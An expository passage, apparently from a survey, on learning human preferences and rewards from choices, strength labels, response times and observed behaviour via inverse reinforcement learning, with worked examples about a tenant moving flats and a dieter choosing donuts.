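The third set of experiments trained simulated robots and a simulated car, without annotators or response times. The preferences came from the true rewards of 5,000 pairs of short recordings, and the strength of each preference was the difference between those rewards. With noiseless rewards and five runs per method, the car merging into traffic reached a final reward of 12.1 with rankings and 11.6 without, and rankings also did better at every level of noise. For a walking robot, rankings did worse (2,364 against 2,532). For a swimming robot, they did far better on average (168 against 21), but the results varied so much between runs that the average means little.

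### Asking annotators how much better

Giving a label such as "much better" takes one more click, or none if the label replaces the plain choice. The repeated verdicts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that such labels contain some information about strength. Verdicts were 74% consistent for "much better" and 59% for "slightly better", and the implied utility difference is about twice as large for "much better". With so few repeats, however, the gap in consistency could be chance.

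Labels that mark each verdict as strong or slight add almost no information about which answer a person prefers. They raise the average information about direction from 0.278 bits to 0.283. They are therefore worth collecting mainly to learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

In the MultiPref experiment, "slight" and "clear" labels raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. They also raised accuracy on MultiPref's own held-out choices from 70.9% to 73.9%. But even random rankings raised that accuracy to 72.2%, and Bradley-Terry reached 74.2% when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. Some of the apparent benefit of strength labels may therefore come from less overfitting.

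With only two grades, the ranking method can't rank two "slight" preferences against each other, so no ranking had more than two comparisons, and a third of the comparisons couldn't be paired with another. A slider would separate more of them but add noise. Participants in the lottery study by Butler and colleagues often stopped just after the slider's label changed, and they confused the size of an improvement with how obvious it was. Separate ratings take longer than choices. The workers timed by Shah and colleagues took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long to rate options as to choose between them.

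For a developer who wants to estimate utility differences now, strength labels are the cheapest of these signals and do little harm. Asking some annotators to repeat a sample of their comparisons on another day would show how often they make the same choice at each label, and that rate converts into a utility difference as in the table above. The difference may vary between annotators, since people can use "much" and "slightly" differently.

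### Collecting times that could be tested

MultiPref contains language data with recorded response times, but the one test on that data failed. Sawarni and colleagues used only simulated times. Neither study therefore gives evidence that timing real annotators improves a reward model for text or images. The positive results with real people come from choices between snacks, gambles and sums of money, which take seconds to read.

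A fairer test would time the decision separately from the reading and the other questions. Annotators could read both answers first and press a key when ready, which would start the clock and bring up two buttons. Questions about strength, categories and reasons would come on the next screen. *ResponseRank* also suggests looking for data with forced choices and simpler forms. A weakness of starting the clock at the key press is that people often make up their minds while reading. Anyone who already prefers one answer when the buttons appear will respond quickly, however slight the preference is.

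Showing the answers one after the other would help measure how much of the decision annotators make while reading. If they then choose faster when the second answer is much better or much worse than the first, the time they take to choose still reflects preference strength. If that time hardly varies, they had already decided before timing began, and the time they spent on the second answer, adjusted for its length, would be the better signal to record.

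## Learning rewards from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's preferences from what she does over time, without asking her anything. For example, we might watch whether a tenant stays, moves, or moves back. Each action reflects both what she wants and what she expects to happen next.

### From single choices to plans

A state is the situation a person is in, and an action is something she can do there. A policy is a rule that gives her action in each state, or the probability of each action if she is not consistent. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of an action as the total reward she can expect if she takes it now and follows her policy afterwards. If later rewards count for less, we can write this as

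$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $V(s')$ is the value of following her policy from there, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is the value of a reward next month as a fraction of the value of the same reward now.

If the task ends after one action, the second term disappears, so the action values are just utilities and the problem reduces to a pairwise choice. In a longer task, a noisy person may still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with differences in $Q$ instead of differences in utility.

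Suppose a tenant's monthly reward is 0 in her old flat, 1 in a new one, and −5 in any month when she moves, in either direction. With a discount factor of 0.9, living in the new flat for good is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Moving now is therefore worth $-5 + 0.9\times10 = 4$. Waiting a month and then moving is worth $0.9\times4 = 3.6$, which is 0.4 less, so she moves now.

That margin depends on the cost of moving, her patience, how much she likes the new flat, and her beliefs. If she thought she had only an even chance of getting the flat after paying to move, moving would be worth $-5 + 0.9\times5 = -0.5$. She would stay, even though she likes the new flat just as much. An analyst who assumed she expected to get it would underestimate how much she likes it.

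### How much behaviour we need to see

Metelli and colleagues estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that would make the observed policy optimal. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, they prove that in the worst case any method needs a number of samples of order at least

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta + S\right)$$

to be within $\epsilon$ of the right set with probability $1-\delta$. "Within $\epsilon$" means that every reward function in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, when rewards lie between −1 and 1. To get one sample, the analyst picks a state, an action and a step, and learns which state follows and what the expert, the person whose behaviour we are studying, would do there. Spreading the samples evenly achieves the bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

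We need most of these samples to learn how the environment works. An error in the probability of reaching the next state can affect the rewards of up to $H$ later steps, so we need to know these probabilities to within about $\epsilon/H$. That takes on the order of $H^2/\epsilon^2$ samples for each of the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, and more if there are many possible next states. With two flats, two actions and twelve months, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 3.5 million samples, leaving out its unknown constant. But if we already know how the environment works and the tenant never contradicts herself, we can learn her whole policy from 24 observations, one for each flat in each month. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about earlier sample-complexity results,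 which all assume a perfectly rational expert.

*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) traces the first upper bound for the feasible set to a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues, in which the analyst could query any state. Lindner and colleagues removed this assumption in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their algorithm, AceIRL, has to reach states by acting in the environment, and it still matches the earlier guarantee. If we have only a fixed set of recordings, the number of recordings we need also depends on how well they cover the situations that matter.

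*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the amount of data by the number of whole trajectories, which are records of everything the expert did from start to finish. It proves that the squared error in a reward's parameters falls as $1/n$ with $n$ trajectories, the same rate we found for pairwise choices with or without response times. It also proves a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for experts who fit the model in environments without randomness.

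| Work | What counts as one sample | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | A query in any state, which returns the next state and the expert's action | Every reward that fits | Order $H^3SA(\log\frac1\delta+S)/\epsilon^2$ |
| Lindner and colleagues | A step of exploration, with the expert's action | Every reward that fits | Same guarantee as with free queries |
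| 2023 work reported in *Offline Inverse RL* | Recorded behaviour | A description equivalent to every reward that fits | Order $H^4S^2C^*/\epsilon^2$, where $C^*$ is larger if coverage is poorer |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | One expert trajectory | The parameters of one reward | Squared error of order $1/n$ |

The error measure in the last row ignores any change to the reward that leaves the expert's behaviour the same. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate the expert's policy and then, by convention, pick one standard reward from all those that fit it. Their error also shrinks as the data grow, but their estimate converges to this standard reward, which may not be the expert's actual reward.

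### Rewards that no amount of behaviour can separate

Ng and Russell, who posed the problem of IRL in 2000, recognised from the start that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Metelli and colleagues use a formula that shows where the ambiguity comes from. With a discount factor, a reward function fits an optimal policy exactly when we can write it as

$$r(s,a) = -G(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\,E[V(s')].$$

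$G(s,a)$ is the value of the best action minus the value of $a$. It is zero for the actions she takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. $V$ can be any function of the state. Setting both to zero gives a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits anything she does.

The freedom to choose $V$ allows potential shaping. We pick a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, add $\gamma\,E[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward for each action and subtract $\Phi(s)$. Over a long sequence of actions, what we add at one step cancels what we subtract at the next, leaving only the first term, $-\Phi(s)$. This term is the same for every action in state $s$, so the gaps between actions do not change.

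For our tenant, let $\Phi$ be 0 in the old flat and 10 in the new one:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | True action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old flat, stay | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Old flat, move | −5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New flat, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| New flat, move back | −5 | −15 | −1.4 | −11.4 |

Under the true reward, she dislikes moving to the new flat but enjoys living there, whereas under the shaped reward she enjoys the move but gets nothing out of living there. Under both, moving to the new flat is better than staying in the old one by 0.4, and staying in the new flat is better than moving back by 11.4.

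Response times can help us estimate the gaps. If she always takes the best action, her moving shows only that $G$ is above zero for staying, and she would move whether the gap was 0.4 or 4. Suppose instead that her decisions follow a drift-diffusion model (DDM) with a barrier of 1 and a drift equal to the gap. She then takes 0.95 units of time on average to decide whether to leave the old flat and 0.09 to decide whether to stay in the new one, and we can work out both gaps from these times. If noise sometimes leads her to choose the worse action, her choices also contain information about the gaps, and the times make our estimates more precise.

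We cannot use response times to determine which of the two rewards is hers, because shaping changes neither gap. The table has four rewards, and knowing the two gaps still leaves the two values of $V$ undetermined.

### What other environments and other questions settle

To tell the two rewards apart, we can observe her in a setting where her actions have different consequences. Suppose an application for the new flat now succeeds only half the time, and she incurs the penalty for moving either way. With the true reward, applying is worth −0.5, so she stays in the old flat, but with the shaped reward she gets 4 each time she applies, so she keeps trying.

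Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two environments are typically enough if they differ in the right way. The experts they consider are noisy, so their choice frequencies reveal the gaps. A change to the reward can go undetected only if it is a potential shaping in both environments. In our example, the rewards for staying force the potentials to match across environments. The reward for moving from the old flat then rules out every potential except one that is equal for both flats, which adds the same constant to every reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that observing more experts' policies cannot determine this constant, which is harmless here because it favours no action over another.

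Changing the discount factor can work as well. Let $l$ be the monthly reward for living in the new flat and $m$ the reward in the month when she moves there, and fix the reward for staying in the old flat at 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of moving is $m + 9l$. We learn only this sum, which is 4, however many such decisions we watch. With a discount factor of 0.5, the value of moving is $m + l$, which is −4, so she stays. The two sums give $l = 1$ and $m = -5$. But people do not change their patience on request, and two people with different patience are unlikely to share the same rewards. For a real tenant, it would be easier to vary the length of the lease.

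Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner who can design any environment needs only on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments to identify a reward over $d$ states to within $\epsilon$. A learner who cannot design environments freely has to make good use of those available. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that some layouts leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited idealised feedback. A reward learned in one of these layouts may fail in another.

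Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which of a fixed set of environments to collect demonstrations in, based on how sensitive the expert's policy is to each possible change in the reward. If a change doesn't affect the expert's policy in one environment, no number of trajectories there will reveal it. Information from different environments adds up, as Fisher information does. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then in the environment that would add most where the estimate is still weak. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that we know how noisy the expert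 is.

We could also ask a different kind of question. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) cites 2023 work by Skalse and colleagues on how much of the reward different sources of data leave undetermined. For example, comparing two recorded stretches of behaviour cannot detect shaping if they have the same start, end and length, because shaping changes a stretch's total reward by an amount that depends only on those three things. But if we ask the tenant whether she would rather spend a month in the new flat or a month in the old one, leaving aside what follows, the true reward predicts a difference of 1 and the shaped reward predicts none. One such question can therefore distinguish the two rewards, even though years of watching her in a single environment would not.

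All of this requires knowing how she discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who don't discount by a fixed factor each month. Suppose one unit of reward now is worth as much to her as four units in three months. If we add 1 to the reward for an immediate option and 4 to the reward for an option that pays in three months, her choice between them stays the same. But for someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.9, four units in three months are worth 2.9 now, so the same change could alter which option is best. Her behaviour therefore may not show which option would be best for her if she discounted consistently.

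### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that preferences can be easier to infer when decisions are made under uncertainty. One example is a government deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, no government would quarantine him, so we can't learn from the decision how the government weighs freedom against public health. If he has symptoms and no test result, governments with different priorities will decide differently.

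The same is true of our first flat-hunter's gamble. If flats A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0 to her, she holds out for A when her chance of getting it is above one in three. If they are worth 1.25, 1 and 0, she holds out only when that chance is above four in five. She would act the same way on both scales if she always knew whether she would get A.

Laidlaw and Russell count each decision as one sample. They assume that the person acts on a threshold $c$ and that we know the probabilities she faces. Let $p_c$ be the density of her decisions near the threshold. To locate the threshold to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

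$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions. If the flat-hunter's chances of getting A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we need 74 decisions to locate her threshold to within 0.05 with 95% probability. With that many, we will probably have seen at least one decision just below the threshold and one just above it. If decisions near the threshold are a tenth as common, we need about 740. If every outcome is certain, $p_c$ is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

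Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the number of decisions needed, provided the person choosing never makes a mistake near the threshold. If the choices were noisy, halving $\epsilon$ would quadruple the number.

A decision maker may still make systematic mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If we know which facts the doctor ignores, we can calculate the probability of a heart attack from the remaining facts, and the same formula applies. If we don't know, we can still recover the threshold under further conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. If we assume only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, we can't identify the threshold even with unlimited data.

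Mistaken beliefs are harder to correct. If the flat-hunter overestimates her chance of getting A by 20 percentage points, she will hold out whenever the true chance is above 13%. An analyst who assumes she knows the true chance will conclude that A is 7.5 times as far above C as B is, when it is only three times as far.

The proof that certain decisions reveal nothing about preference strength covers only what people choose, so response times could provide some of the missing information. Suppose two scales both put B 1 above C, but the first puts A 2 above B and the second puts A only 0.25 above B. In a drift-diffusion model (DDM) with a barrier of 1, a person takes 0.76 units of time on average to choose B over C on either scale. Choosing A over B takes an average of 0.48 on the first scale and 0.98 on the second. We can therefore tell the scales apart by checking which of the two choices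 is faster on average.

### Values and flaws in planning

We have assumed that we know roughly how people turn their preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could learn without that assumption. In their terms, a planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all of a person's biases. We observe only the behaviour that the planner and the reward function produce together.

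We could explain the tenant's move in at least four ways. She may want the new flat and plan well. She may hate it and plan so perversely that she always picks the worst action for herself. She may want nothing and act from fixed reflexes. Or she may consider only immediate reward and be rewarded for exactly the actions she takes. All four explanations predict the same behaviour. Observing her in more environments would have settled the ambiguity due to shaping, but it need not settle this one, because a perverse planner with reversed preferences acts like a good planner in every environment.

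An assistant that accepted any explanation that fits could do great harm. Suppose it must choose between two flats for her, and she values one at 1 and the other at −1. If it picks one without knowing which she prefers, she may end up 2 worse off than with the other. If it tosses a coin, she is on average 1 worse off than with her preferred flat, whichever that is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof that, for any policy the assistant follows, the loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

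When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The explanation from reflexes requires little more than a description of the behaviour, so hardly any explanation can be shorter. The explanation with a perverse planner adds only two minus signs to the one with a sensible planner.

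They argue that a realistic explanation has to be longer because it must describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include its strength for each product and each person. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody can write down the realistic explanation and measure its length.

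One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, and restrict their claim to languages that can express simple operations briefly. Another objection is that biases may be sensible responses to limited time and memory, in which case we could derive the planner from those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

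The most natural reply to the theorem is that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that they did not learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and think that a small set of them might be enough for a machine too. Laidlaw and Russell's results support this, since assuming that the doctor makes the best use of a limited set of facts is enough to recover the exact threshold from biased decisions. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) instead assumes that people form plans with limited effort and revise them as they go. Under this assumption, someone who walks into a dead end may have wanted what lay beyond it. The theorem does not rule out such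 methods, but their conclusions depend on assumptions that behaviour cannot fully test.

The theorem still holds when we observe response times. If we reverse both the tenant's preferences and her planner, the differences in value between her options stay the same size, so the predicted times don't change. An explanation that treats her choices as reflexes can also fit the times by assuming that some reflexes are slow. Response times become useful once we assume that people generally try to get what they want and think longer about some decisions than others. We can then use them to ask whether she weighed her options or acted from habit.

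### Inferring goals from pauses

*Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) tested whether planning time reveals someone's goal. Fifty people solved 24 puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked positions. Each puzzle had one box and four positions it might be meant for. The first move was always forced, so it gave no information about which position the player was aiming for. An algorithm that used only the actions gave the true goal an average rank of 2.5 out of 4, the same as guessing. When the algorithm also used the time before the first move, the average rank improved to 1.75.

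In a puzzle, a player's pause reflects how much planning her goal requires, so she may pause over a difficult goal however strongly she wants it. Our earlier estimates treated a slow answer as a sign that two options were close in utility. If we applied the DDM to her pause, we would wrongly infer a weak preference from the time she spent planning.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test on ten kinds of planning problem, in which the algorithm saw only the first quarter of the actions. A simulated planner supplied the times. The table shows the score for the rank of the true goal, where lower is better and guessing scores 10:

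| How the algorithm used the evidence | Actions alone | Times from the right planner | Times from a simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared complete plans | 6.22 | 3.82 | 7.10 |
| Judged each step separately | 6.06 | 3.76 | 7.48 |
| Compared complete plans, with times only breaking ties | 6.22 | 4.43 | 6.16 |

The middle column shows the most that decision times could improve the inferences, because the algorithm predicted the times with the same planner that had produced them. The simple formula predicted a longer pause when the two best actions had similar estimated costs, which is close to assuming that decision time depends on the gap between action values. Using this formula made the inferences worse than ignoring the times. Using the times only to break ties avoided this problem but lost some of the benefit.

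People also draw conclusions from such pauses, though cautiously. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the same 50 people watched a player take either half a second or three seconds over a move. They were more likely to think the player was aiming for the easy goal after the short pause. After the long pause, they still favoured the easy goal, whereas the algorithm switched to the hard one.

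In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) recruited 100 people to compare how a player's pauses and actions affect observers' judgements about the player's goal. When participants solved the puzzles themselves, they spent 2.84 seconds on the key move for an easy goal and 7.75 seconds for a hard one, so the length of a pause was a clue to the goal. As observers, they gave the easy goal an average probability of 0.86 after a short pause and 0.75 after a long one, which means the odds on the easy goal were about twice as high after the short pause. In puzzles where the player's action differed instead, the odds changed about 13-fold.

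The 2024 study found that adding response times to models of these judgements did not improve the models overall. It helped on maps with one easy and one hard goal, but hurt on the others. On maps where the player might have been choosing between two routes to a goal, a long pause hardly changed the observers' judgements.

These experiments deal with the easiest case, in which the player has one fixed goal and the experimenter knows the possible goals. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a player may plan several moves at once and then carry them out quickly. The time before each move is then a poor measure of how hard that move was to choose. In familiar situations, people may act without looking ahead. We would need to find out which moves a person planned before using their response times, but those times are also our main evidence of which moves they planned.

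The timing of an intervention may be easier to interpret. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) infers a person's goal from when she corrects a robot, from where she moves it, and from both together. Suppose a robot arm could be reaching for either of two cups until it turns left. If she grabs it just after the turn, she probably wants the cup on the right. We don't have to model her deliberation in detail, only what she could have inferred from the robot's movement by then.

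### From behaviour to values

People's values matter especially in emergencies, which we rarely see. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) bounds the probability of missing at least one state that the expert visits. If there are $S$ such states and the rarest appears in a fraction $p$ of trajectories, this probability is at most $S(1-p)^N$ after $N$ trajectories. With ten states, 51 trajectories are enough to keep it below 5% if the rarest state appears in one of every ten trajectories. If the rarest state appears in one of every thousand, we need about 5,300 trajectories, and even then we will see it only about five times on average. Response times don't help with a decision we never saw. We could describe an emergency and ask people what they would do, but Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may judge a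 described situation differently from one they experience.

More data also help less when preferences change. Suppose we want to know how much a tenant values quiet today. Each month of behaviour gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.3, and the true value drifts at random by about 0.1 a month. Averaging the last five months gives a typical error of 0.17, but averaging two years gives 0.28, hardly better than the 0.3 from the last month alone. Preferences can also change within a conversation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of choices between gambles in which some people changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

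A person may also act against what she would choose on reflection. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models someone on a diet who can have a donut or a kale smoothie. Her impulsive side values the donut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while her deliberate side values them at −1 and 1. The model subtracts 5 from an option's deliberate value for each unit of impulsive reward she gives up by choosing it. If she chooses now, the donut is worth −1 and the smoothie $1 - 5 = -4$, so she takes the donut. Her impulsive side discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.6 per step and her deliberate side by 0.99, so if she chooses two steps ahead, the smoothie is worth 0.16 more than the donut.

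Response times would make the misunderstanding worse. If her decisions follow a DDM with a barrier of 1 and these differences as drifts, she needs on average 0.33 units of time to choose the donut and 0.99 to choose the smoothie in advance. An analyst would infer a strong preference for the donut and a very weak one for the smoothie, although on reflection she prefers the smoothie by 2.

An assistant that assumes she is rational may therefore put donuts within easy reach. In the paper's simulations, a person like this sometimes takes a long detour to avoid passing the donut. This is evidence that she doesn't want to give in to temptation, and the paper adapts IRL to detect such detours. But to conclude that the assistant should keep donuts away from her, we have to decide that her deliberate side reflects what she really wants. The paper assumes this, and her behaviour alone can't confirm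 it. We could ask her which choice she wants the assistant to support.
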